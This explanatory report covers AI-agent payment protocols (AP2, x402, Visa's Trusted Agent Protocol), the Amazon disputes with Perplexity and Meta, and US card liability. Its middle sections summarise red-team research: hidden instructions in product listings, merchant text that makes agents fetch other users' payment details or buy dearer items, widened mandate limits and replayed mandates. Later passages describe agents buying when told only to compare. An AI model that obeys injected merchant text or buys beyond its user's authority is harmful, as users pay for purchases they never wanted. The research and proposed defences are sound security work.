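Google and Mastercard have given their designs, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that developed the passkey login standard. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as a starting point for specifications on purchases by agents, according to FIDO Alliance (2026). A second group works on how users delegate actions to agents and how services can recognise authorised agents. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at its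 launch.

Neither donated design is a finished FIDO standard. The alliance said in April 2026 that its members would review the designs and develop them further, so the final rules may differ from version 0.2. Mastercard maintains Verifiable Intent, which is still a draft at version 0.1. The companies that chair these groups also sell competing payment services and agents. Their involvement may help adoption, but it gives shoppers no direct say in what a mandate must contain.

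Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a separate standard that lets an agent find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and track the order. An optional extension carries AP2 mandates. UCP requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature on the cart, so whoever signs the mandate also signs the merchant's exact offer. The extension was still changing in the summer, with a version dated 25 August in UCP (2026).

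Merchants will probably have to support several standards. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that no single protocol is likely to win and that waiting for a winner would be a mistake. The same agent might therefore need a mandate at one shop but not at another. AP2 has an error code for merchants that don't support mandates, and the agent can then send the user to an ordinary checkout.

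### Do any live services use mandates?

It is unclear whether any consumer service uses AP2 mandates for real purchases. More than 60 companies were working with Google on AP2 at its launch, but that doesn't show how many have built it into a product. Lumar (2026), a company that assesses whether websites are ready for AI agents, described AP2 as in "early pilots" in late July and found no verified deployment outside Google.

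AP2's documentation also describes the main use as still to come, with the protocol becoming critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents. The downloadable sample agents use simulated payment companies, so they don't transfer any money.

Google's Gemini assistant may be the first widely available product to use signed payment mandates. In November 2026, Google began to roll out a Task mode that can complete purchases within spending caps. Newsroom America filed its report on the rollout under "Agent Payments Protocol", but the label is weak evidence that users sign mandates, and spending caps can work without them.

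Probably few shops can accept mandates through UCP. Google said in 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce supported it, but only 26 sites had adopted it by early September, according to *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026). Even those sites may not accept mandates, because UCP's AP2 extension is optional.

Fintech News Singapore reported that Mastercard said it would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, within months of the launch. It is unclear whether Mastercard has done so. OpenAI's plan for advance approvals in ChatGPT Wallet includes records of what the user authorized, which may or may not be signed mandates.

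## Can a purchase be validly signed and still not be what the user wanted?

A purchase can be validly signed and still not be what the user wanted, because a signature protects a cart only against changes made after signing. Suppose a user asks for wireless headphones under $150, and a shop sells one pair at $99 and a similar pair at $144. If the shop falsely lists the $99 pair as out of stock, the agent may put the $144 pair in the cart. The shop signs the checkout, the user or the agent signs the mandates, and every signature and hash is correct. The signed record does not include the false stock status or the cheaper pair.

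*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a validly signed purchase can still differ from what the user wanted under version 0.2 of AP2, Google's protocol for signed mandates. Product listings, messages between agents and the results of software tools all shape a purchase, but they are not part of the signed mandates. An attacker can therefore manipulate a purchase by influencing what the agent reads beforehand, without forging a signature.

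### What a present user can catch

A user who is present approves the finished cart, but an absent user has approved only limits. The table shows this difference for the headphones order, using invented prices.

| What goes wrong before signing | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| A warranty raises the total to $171 | The screen shows a total above $150 | The credential provider declines the payment, if the mandate contains the $150 limit |
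| The agent mistakes a wired pair for a wireless one | The product title may reveal it | The user can catch it only earlier, when signing the list of acceptable products |
| A false stock claim leads the agent to the $144 pair | The user sees $144, but not the $99 pair | The order is within every limit |
| The agent writes a limit of $200 instead of $150 | The user still approves the actual total | The user can catch it only when signing the limits |

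Neither user is likely to catch the false stock claim, because nothing on the approval screen is wrong. A user who is present could search for a cheaper pair, but then the agent would save them little work.

The failure in the last row can happen without an attacker. One of the threats Aviv and colleagues list is an agent that fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the user. If a user who won't be present for the purchase signs those limits without reading them, they have authorized whatever the agent guessed.

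For a present user, the approval screen may be the only check on the price. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), AP2's code includes two sample shopping agents, and the one for present users creates both mandates without any constraints. AP2's own software tests confirm that an empty list of constraints produces no violations. This fits the protocol's design, in which a present user approves the exact amount, but a company that builds on this sample gets no automatic check against the $150 in the original request. The sample for absent users does set an amount range and a list of allowed payees.

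### Misleading text in a product listing

The first published attack of this kind on AP2 was a small experiment from January 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a four-agent shopping system, running entirely on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary runs, it ranked suitable products first. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction, that product came first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand.

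In a second attack, a dishonest user tried to get the system to reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues measured which product came first, not what the user bought, so a user who was present could still have rejected the shoes. They also used only one request and one model, with no defences.

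Louck and colleagues tested AP2's version 0.2 sample agent with its default Gemini Flash-Lite models, following the attacks through to the signed cart. All three of their attacks involve an honest user and a dishonest merchant.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Response of the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches another user's payment details | 90% | Blocks it |
| The agent builds a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% | Blocks it |
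| The agent picks a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or how products are related | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm |

The third attack is the hardest to prevent because the text contains no instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a product listing, but a shopping agent has to rely on some of the facts there. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study, on three other agent frameworks and on Google's own consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company, so training can probably help. But a buyer would have trouble choosing a resistant model, because neither vendor nor price predicted resistance.

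These rates apply to shops that try to mislead the agent, so they don't show how often ordinary purchases go wrong.

The proposed defence, A-VIP, works outside the language model. It prevents the agent from naming another user's account when it looks up payment methods. It also compares each item in the cart with the listing the user saw, using only simple arithmetic and identity checks. These measures stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. The third attack leaves a cart that matches the listing, so A-VIP can only flag spending that the user's request didn't authorize. Louck and colleagues say that unnecessary confirmations disappear if the user states a budget. But a $150 budget would authorize a $144 pair, so stating one may also remove the warning that would have helped.

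### Using one mandate twice

A replay is the repeated use of a valid authorization. If a payment company accepts the same $139 mandate twice, the user pays $278, and the signature is valid both times. A criminal can do this deliberately, but an agent can also cause it by resending a request after a timeout.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, who work at eBay, found that AP2 did not require payment companies to keep track of used mandates. It also did not ensure that a mandate for one merchant would fail at another when both used the same payment processor. They proposed two additional checks. The first puts a hash of the purchase's circumstances in the mandate:

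H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The verifier recalculates *H* from the actual request and rejects the mandate if the two values differ. For the second check, each mandate has a unique number, which the verifier records on first use and rejects if it appears again.

In a simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while one with both additions stopped all of them. This follows almost directly from the setup, because software that keeps no record of used mandates can't detect a repeat. The more informative result is that the checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is a poor reason to leave them out.

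Lan and colleagues studied version 0.1. Version 0.2 added defences against replay, according to Aviv and colleagues. For example, the shared checkout hash makes a payment mandate fail if someone attaches it to another cart.

Version 0.2 doesn't completely prevent replay, because a credential provider may still accept a second order under the same open mandate. Aviv and colleagues still list replay as a threat and rate it a medium risk, slightly higher where several agents could use the same mandate at once.

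### Forty-eight threats and a $50 camera

*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed security study of version 0.2 so far. Aviv and colleagues divided a purchase into five phases and considered five ways to set up the agents and their tools. They found 48 threats and scored each one with a formula that averages two ratings from 0 to 10:

score = 0.97 × (severity + agent factors) ÷ 2

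The severity rating covers how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. The second rating covers features of AI agents that make an attack worse, such as acting without supervision. Misleading context before signing, the problem in the headphones example, gets 8.3 and 6.5, for a score of 7.2. Scores of 7.0 or higher count as high risk, and eight threats reach that level in at least one setup.

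One person assigned the original scores. Eight others then rated 25 of the threats and gave the same risk level in 111 of 120 ratings. The ratings are fairly consistent, but they are judgments and don't estimate how often an attack will happen.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-risk threats in five attacks. The one closest to an ordinary shopping mistake starts with a user who asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves:

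1. An update to the agent's prompts has relaxed the rule that it must warn the user if a mandate goes beyond the request.
2. The merchant claims that the purchase may need room for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee.
3. The agent copies the range into the open mandate and leaves out any restriction on who may receive the money.
4. The approval screen presents both as room for changes at checkout. The user sees no warning and signs.
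5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the final mandates.

The payment passes every check because $80 is within the signed limit. But the attack needs the relaxed rule, a dishonest merchant and a user who accepts the explanation on the screen. The screen showed the $80, so this is partly a failure of the approval prompt.

They propose that ordinary software enforce the warning rule, so that a change of prompt can't weaken it. They would also let a merchant's text supply a price or a fee but never raise a limit or remove a restriction. The approval screen should show the exact maximum, make clear if any seller could receive the money, and refuse a limit above the one the user stated. That refusal would have stopped this attack even if all the other measures had failed, provided the screen gets the original $50 limit from the user and not from the agent.

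The other four demonstrations are mostly about theft and weakened security.

| Weakness | Outcome | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share a set of tools without checking who is calling | A rival merchant gets the credential provider to perform restricted operations | Tie each tool to one server and require signed calls |
| A payment company mixes the records of several merchants | One merchant obtains a payment token belonging to another's customer | Label every record with its merchant and check the caller |
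| The agent accepts a lookalike of the AP2 version it expects | The purchase falls back to version 0.1 and loses the newer replay protection | Require an exact match, or cancel |
| The agent can edit the fraud-risk data sent with a payment | Someone with a stolen card skips an identity check | Accept this data only with an authorized source's signature |

No complete public AP2 deployment existed at the time, so Aviv and colleagues ran the attacks on a system they built. They acknowledge that live services may not have the same weaknesses. They also didn't test whether a bank's or card network's fraud checks would catch the payments.

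They offer companies a scanner for these threats, but it missed some even in their own system. With all its checks turned on, it found between half and all of the planted weaknesses, depending on the setup. In the setup with several cooperating agents, it never detected misleading context before signing.

### The same gap in other protocols

Other protocols for agent payments have similar problems. *SoK*, an April 2026 review by Mao, Wang and colleagues, describes 12 ways in which a failure in one part of an agent payment system can cause harm in another. They found these by taking pairs of components and checking whether a fault in the first could get past the second's defences. In the headphones example, the false stock claim misleads the model, and the payment system then correctly charges for the wrong choice. The review acknowledges that some of the 12 have little direct evidence behind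 them.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the protocols' rules. They modeled AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and two others mathematically, then used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad result, such as one payment credential causing several charges. The search covers delays, retries and simultaneous sessions, which are easy to miss in ordinary testing.

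Of the 86 test cases Jiang and colleagues examined, 46 reproduced known or expected behaviour and 40 revealed undocumented problems. For each violation they kept, they added the missing rule to the model and confirmed that this removed the violation. They also checked ten representative findings outside the main models, by running code or tracing the steps in the protocol's documents. The 40 problems are spread over four protocols, so the total is only weak evidence about AP2 alone.

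The analysis assumes the agent may do anything the protocol allows, whatever the reason. It can detect an agent that pays twice or pays the wrong party, but it can't determine whether the user would have preferred the $99 headphones, because the protocol contains no record of that preference.

### A $25 permit that outlives its deadline

Stablecoin payments add another gap, between the mandate and what the user's digital wallet signs. One common method is x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price, a currency and a payment address. The agent sends back a signed payment, and a company acting as a facilitator usually checks it and submits it to the blockchain. According to Jiang and colleagues, x402's reported volume was more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period.

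On a blockchain, a program called a smart contract decides what a signed payment allows, without access to the mandate. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a coffee subscription. The user allows the agent to pay a particular shop up to $25 by Friday. The wallet signs a *permit* that names the shop, $25 and Friday's date. Everything on the screen matches the request.

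However, a permit only gives the shop an allowance to take money from the user's account, and Friday is just the deadline for activating it. Once active, the allowance has no end date and lets the shop send the $25 to any address. If someone steals the shop's key a month later, they can take the money.

You and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. Instead of comparing the displayed details with the mandate, a wallet should consider every transfer that the signed object makes possible:

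Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

Here σ is the signed object, and Auth(σ) is the set of all sequences of transfers that anyone holding it could cause. ⟦M⟧ is the set of sequences that the mandate *M* allows. The object passes only if every sequence in Auth(σ) is also in ⟦M⟧. In practice, the object has to fix who receives the money, cap the total, and stop working when the mandate expires. The coffee permit caps the total at $25, but it doesn't fix the recipient or stop working when the mandate expires.

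The researchers built a checker called Closure to apply this test and generated 2,130 signed objects to try it on. They ran 62,979 short attack programs against copies of the smart contracts. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one attack moved money in a way the mandate didn't allow. The table shows how many of these objects each check accepted.

| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
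|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and look for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Compare the payee, amount, currency and network | 570 |
| Compare those details and the expiry date | 295 |
| Allow only approved addresses, with the right amount and currency | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

Two common checks, an expiry-date comparison and a list of approved addresses, accepted the same 265 violating objects. Closure rejected all 1,680 violating objects and accepted the other 450 objects.

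The 265 are less alarming than they sound, because only 90 are permits or similar objects that let someone redirect the money or spend it late. Another 90 become valid before the mandate starts, and 55 allow payments totaling a tiny fraction of a cent more than the mandate's cap. The remaining 30 are pairs of authorizations for a single payment, which an agent might create when it retries an order. These pairs matter more for shopping because each authorization looks correct and the user can pay twice.

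Closure's perfect score also calls for some caution, because You et al. chose the faults and wrote both the checker and most of the attacks. They did use a separate tool that composed its own attacks, and it found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. But the objects came from a generator, so the results don't show how often real agents or shops produce bad ones.

The coffee permit may be rare. The paper's list of current agent payment methods includes no permit made out to a shop. AP2's sample code for x402 uses a different kind of authorization, which fixes the recipient and the amount and expires at a set time. The example is better read as a warning to developers who might choose a permit because its details look right.

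### Which order did the payment cover?

A second paper by the same group, *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), examines which terms of a mandate the blockchain enforces in the more common kind of x402 payment. This standard payment fixes the recipient, the amount and the deadline, but not who may submit the payment or which order it is for.

Researchers tested 12 ways to authorize a payment against nine kinds of violation, using contract code copied from a live network. All 31,800 trials matched the researchers' predictions. Each combination gave the same result in all 300 of its trials, so the trials amount to 106 separate tests.

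Unlike the first paper, this one examines real payments, using a sample of 26,653 stablecoin authorizations that people or agents had used between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who got hold of the signed authorization could have submitted it. They could not have changed the recipient or the amount, but they could have delayed the payment, typically by up to five minutes, or presented it as payment for a second order at the same price. Reusing a payment this way hurts the shop more than the buyer. If two customers' agents each order the $139 headphones, a shop that checks only the amount and its own address might ship both pairs after one payment.

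Few of the sampled payments were probably for goods. The median was about half a cent, and 99% were below one dollar.

The proposed fix, MandateLock, puts a hash of the mandate's terms into the payment's serial number. A small smart contract then checks the terms, the submitter and the time before forwarding the money to the shop. In the researchers' tests, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. Its network fee was 25%, or about $0.0002, higher than the fee for a simpler payment that only the recipient can submit.

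The drawback is that the payment now goes to the contract first, so when the researchers tried it with the popular MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed the contract's address instead of the shop's. Until wallets can display the terms behind the hash, this fix makes the payment safer after signing but gives a user who is present less to check before signing.

### What the designers say

Google's designers expected some attacks on the agent to succeed. AP2's security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, relies on the limits in the mandates to keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded". By that standard, the protocol has not failed if a false claim leads the agent to buy the $144 pair, because the user had agreed to spend up to $150.

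This is a reasonable aim for a payment protocol, which can compare amounts but can't check whether a listing is true. The reply is weaker where no limit exists, as in the sample agent for users who are present, or where the merchant has influenced the limit, as with the camera. It also doesn't cover the attack that fetches another user's payment details, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues reported that attack to Google through its bug bounty programme.

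It is unclear whether Google has publicly responded to the individual findings. Jiang et al. informed the developers of all four protocols and say several problems are still being investigated or fixed. You et al. had not yet contacted the developers when they released their paper on permits, but planned to do so before formal publication.

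## What does a card network's agent credential prove?

A card network's agent credential proves that a request to a shop's website came from an agent registered with that network. It can't show whether the customer wanted the agent to buy anything. It is mainly useful to the shop, which has to decide whether to serve an automated visitor before there is a cart or payment to check.

### What the shop sees

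When a browser agent logs in to a customer's account, the shop receives much the same requests as it would from the customer. Meta's Muse, for example, operates a real browser, so the shop records an ordinary customer session. Meta says in its description of Muse's design that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026).

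A criminal with a stolen password can use an automated browser too. A shop can reduce this fraud by blocking every visitor that behaves like a program, but it then loses real orders. Shops can also block agents by accident, as NDTV Profit reports Target has done.

The older ways to recognise a program depend on it identifying itself accurately. A browser or bot sends a label called a user-agent string with each request, but it can send any label. A shop can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists programs that should stay away but can't block them. On 22 September 2026, Amazon's file listed 99 agents that should stay off the entire site. Muse wasn't among them because Meta's documentation gives no name for it to be listed under.

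### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa and more than ten partners introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, according to Visa (2025). It replaces the label with a digital signature that the shop can check. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that a valid signature shows the request is authentic and unaltered.

Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe the process at Cloudflare, a company that filters bots for websites and worked with Visa and Mastercard on their schemes. For an agent that opens a page of headphones, it works as follows:

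1. The agent's developer registers it with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory.
2. The agent's software signs the request with the matching private key. It adds a creation time, an expiry time, a code for one use (a nonce), and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, gets the public key from the directory.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. In Cloudflare's example, a signature lasts one hour.
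5. It checks that nobody has recently used the same nonce. If a criminal copies the request and sends it again, the copy fails.
6. It checks the tag, then rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature with the public key.

In the example, the signed text *b* contains

b = (site, page, created, expires, key ID, algorithm, nonce, tag)

The cart and the price aren't in *b*, so this signature can't show that a customer agreed to pay $139. The example also uses a general tag, but the listed checks require the browsing tag, so if a developer copied the example exactly, the agent might be rejected.

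The agent can also send data showing whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and data that helps with payment, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* describes the payment data as optional.

### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses the Web Bot Auth signing method, and Cloudflare runs the same checks for it. Mastercard keeps its own directory, so an agent registered only with Visa won't appear there. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth.

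Under both schemes, the shop can tell the agent how it wants to be paid. The agent might use a payment token from the card network, fill in the shop's guest checkout, or make a very small payment through a separate system. The shop uses the agent's registration to identify which agent is visiting, and the payment companies use a token to identify which card to charge. A token can also limit the amount, but the agent's signature doesn't set that limit.

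Cloudflare planned to offer shops a single rule that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past their other bot defences. The rule would stop shops from wrongly blocking some customers' orders. It would also admit a registered agent that had just obeyed a malicious instruction on another website, because the agent's signature would still be valid.

### Four different claims

People can easily read more into "trusted agent" than the signature supports. A shop might want evidence for any of four claims.

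| Claim | Evidence from the signed request | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| This is a known agent | Strong, unless someone has stolen the private key | Prompt removal of stolen keys from the directory |
| It acts for this customer | The customer data that the agent sends | A credential from the customer or their bank |
| The customer authorized this purchase | Only that the agent intends to pay | A record of the customer's approval |
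| The purchase is what the customer wanted | None | The original request and accurate product data |

The two schemes offer about the same evidence here. Both let a shop link an agent to a customer, but the reliability of that link depends on who vouches for it. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party description, the agent signs the customer data with the same key it uses to sign its web request. If so, the customer hasn't signed anything, and the shop is relying on the agent's developer to have identified the right customer.

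Visa and Mastercard each have a tool that can provide evidence that the customer authorized the purchase. Visa can compare the purchase total with a threshold in an instruction that the agent registered earlier, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent adds the customer's signature. Neither tool is part of the web request that identifies the agent.

All four failed headphones orders could come from a registered agent with valid signatures. The signature doesn't cover the product or the total, so the wired pair and the $171 order both get through. The nonce stops someone else from copying a request, but the agent can still place a duplicate order by signing it with a new nonce.

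If the user asks only for a comparison but the agent decides to buy, the tag changes from browsing to paying. The shop can see that change but can't tell whether the user asked for a purchase, so Operator could have bought the eggs even if it had signed every request correctly.

The signature stops a criminal's bot from posing as a well-known agent. But the bot can pose as a person by sending no signature, since human shoppers don't sign their requests. Shops therefore still need their ordinary fraud checks for every visitor without a credential.

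### When the records don't join up

In an August 2026 analysis for Fortune, Aashis Luitel of the University of the Cumberlands points out that a shop may recognise the company behind an agent without identifying the particular agent. The payment company may also label the same customer differently from the shop.

In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a charge. All three records can be accurate even if nothing links the charge to the instruction. The agent may have accessed the account with a permission the user gave weeks earlier, which still allowed checkout.

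Suppose two customers of the same provider each have an agent at the same shop. One asked for headphones, and the other asked only for a comparison. The shop can't tell from the provider's name which customer a $139 order belongs to. An account login may identify the customer, but it won't show which of that customer's requests led to the order.

Luitel proposes a task reference, a random code that identifies one job. Every company involved would store the code with its own records. The provider would sign a record linking the code to the user's account, the agent and the limits the user approved. The shop would check the purchase against those limits before accepting it, so a limit such as "find but do not buy" would block the order. The code should be short-lived, because companies could otherwise use it to track a customer from one service to another.

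The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop technical standards for checking a user's delegation. But it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it doesn't yet address an agent visiting an unfamiliar shop.

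### How widely shops and agents use the credentials

In December 2025, Visa announced hundreds of live agent purchases, made in controlled trials with its partners. More than 20 agents and supporting companies were connecting directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce, its wider programme for agent payments. In one pilot, the payment company Skyfire demonstrated a Consumer Reports shopping agent buying Bose headphones through a browser.

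These trials provide little evidence of how safe the payments are. Visa didn't say in its announcement how many purchases were disputed or fraudulent, or how many used the Trusted Agent Protocol. Even if 300 purchases had gone through without fraud, the true fraud rate could be almost 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It is unclear whether anyone outside the companies has measured how the credentials affect fraud or mistaken purchases.

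Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. The consulting firm Bain estimates that agents lead 0.4% of transactions worldwide and 0.2% of total transaction value, NDTV Profit reported in November. The average agent purchase would then be about half the size of the average transaction. Bain's estimate isn't limited to agents with credentials, so it doesn't show how many shops check credentials.

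### Amazon against Perplexity

A shop can know that an agent acts for a real customer and still refuse to serve it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when the assistant was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

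Amazon had told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer-access laws. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

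The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains that the hacking law applies to a person or company that "accesses" a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

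Amazon argued that Perplexity controlled the assistant because its servers decided what to do next. The court thought this argument stretched an anti-hacking law too far. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon had also warned that the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Tests of shopping agents make that plausible, but the court found only weak evidence that it threatened Amazon's customer relationships. The evidence on security was also limited, since only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

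The ruling was only about a temporary order, and the judges said other facts could lead to a different answer on access. They also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. The ruling does not establish that a customer has authorized every purchase an agent makes in their account.

On 10 September the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

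At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since narrowed the case but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That ruling, reported on 1 December, doesn't decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

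### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's options. Users saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Customers accept those conditions when they open an account, but Meta isn't a party to them. Amazon was therefore enforcing its agreement with customers because of how Meta had designed its product.

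*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store login details. Meta says it keeps passwords and card numbers in secure storage, where the agent can't see them. The companies seem to agree that Meta stores the login details but disagree about whether that is safe and whether Amazon should have a say. Even perfect storage wouldn't stop a logged-in agent from reading the customer's order history and other private pages.

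A lawsuit gives another reason to worry about what agents collect. In November, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, alleging that it recorded the web addresses they visited after they had turned collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. Its advertising brought in more than $68 billion in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026), and much of the value of those ads depends on people seeing sponsored products. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In the ACES mock shop, a "Sponsored" label made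 the models slightly less likely to choose a product.

Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, thinks Amazon wants to remain the "front door" to online shopping. Amazon's own agents compete with Muse for that position. But Amazon does follow its own rule in one respect, since its Buy for Me feature, which buys from other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

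Civil-liberties groups supported users' choice of tools in the Perplexity case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that it and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The judges also thought that banning Perplexity's assistant would limit consumer choice. Customers can still use Amazon's assistant, but Amazon has less reason to have it send them to a cheaper competitor.

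A credential would settle only part of this dispute. If Muse signed its requests, Amazon could no longer complain that Muse hides its identity, but it could also block Muse more easily. Credentials work best where the shop already wants the agent's business, because a company that expects a shop to block its agent has a reason not to identify it.

Shops differ widely in what they let agents do. According to NDTV Profit, Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents, while eBay and Kohl's restrict or block some of what agents do. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. The browsing and paying tags would make that rule easier to apply to agents that sign their requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company could work with outside agents on the right commercial terms.

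These policies can also change what a user buys. If Amazon has the best wireless headphones for $119 but blocks the agent, the agent might buy a $139 pair from a shop that allows it. That order has a valid signature and is under the user's $150 limit, but the user has paid $20 more because of a block they may not know about.

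## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

In the United States, a user whose agent buys the wrong thing will probably have to pay for it unless the shop takes it back. Federal law protects cardholders well against thieves and against shops that send the wrong goods. It helps much less when the user gave the agent access to a card and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. How the law applies to AI agents is still largely untested, and several of the companies involved have terms that make the user bear the loss.

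### Credit cards and "unauthorized use"

Regulation Z, a federal rule on consumer credit, limits a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized use" of a credit card to $50. The definition appears in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the rule with its official comments. A payment must meet three conditions:

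1. A person other than the cardholder uses the card.
2. That person has no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it.
3. The cardholder gets no benefit from the use.

Actual authority is permission that the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers whatever that permission reasonably includes. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone has permission. State law usually determines whether a person had any of these kinds of authority.

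One official comment covers a situation close to that of a shopping agent. A cardholder who gives a card to a family member or coworker to make purchases is liable for those purchases, even ones that go beyond the permission, until the cardholder tells the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, a user who set a $150 limit would owe the full $171 for the headphones, shipping and warranty.

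Courts have applied these ideas to people. In a 2004 case published on FindLaw, an employee of an architecture firm ran up charges on its American Express card. She had no actual or implied authority, so the court had to decide whether she had apparent authority. It held that the firm had created the appearance of authority for later charges by continuing to pay the bills. An earlier case that the judges cited is more like an agent's mistake. A company let a pilot charge fuel for some flights, but he also charged fuel for others, and the company had to pay.

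An AI agent isn't a person, but this doesn't clearly help the user. A court could treat the agent as the cardholder's tool, so nobody else would have used the card and the first condition wouldn't be met. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned similarly, though about a hacking law. A court could also treat the company behind the agent as the "person". It would then have to decide what authority the user had given, and the comment about family members would count against the user.

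The user's best argument is that they never gave the agent authority to buy. The comment covers a cardholder who both hands over the card and grants authority to make purchases. Geoffrey Fowler, for example, had let Operator into his grocery accounts only to look up prices. But the bank could reply that the order came from his own account, so the shop had good reason to think it was his.

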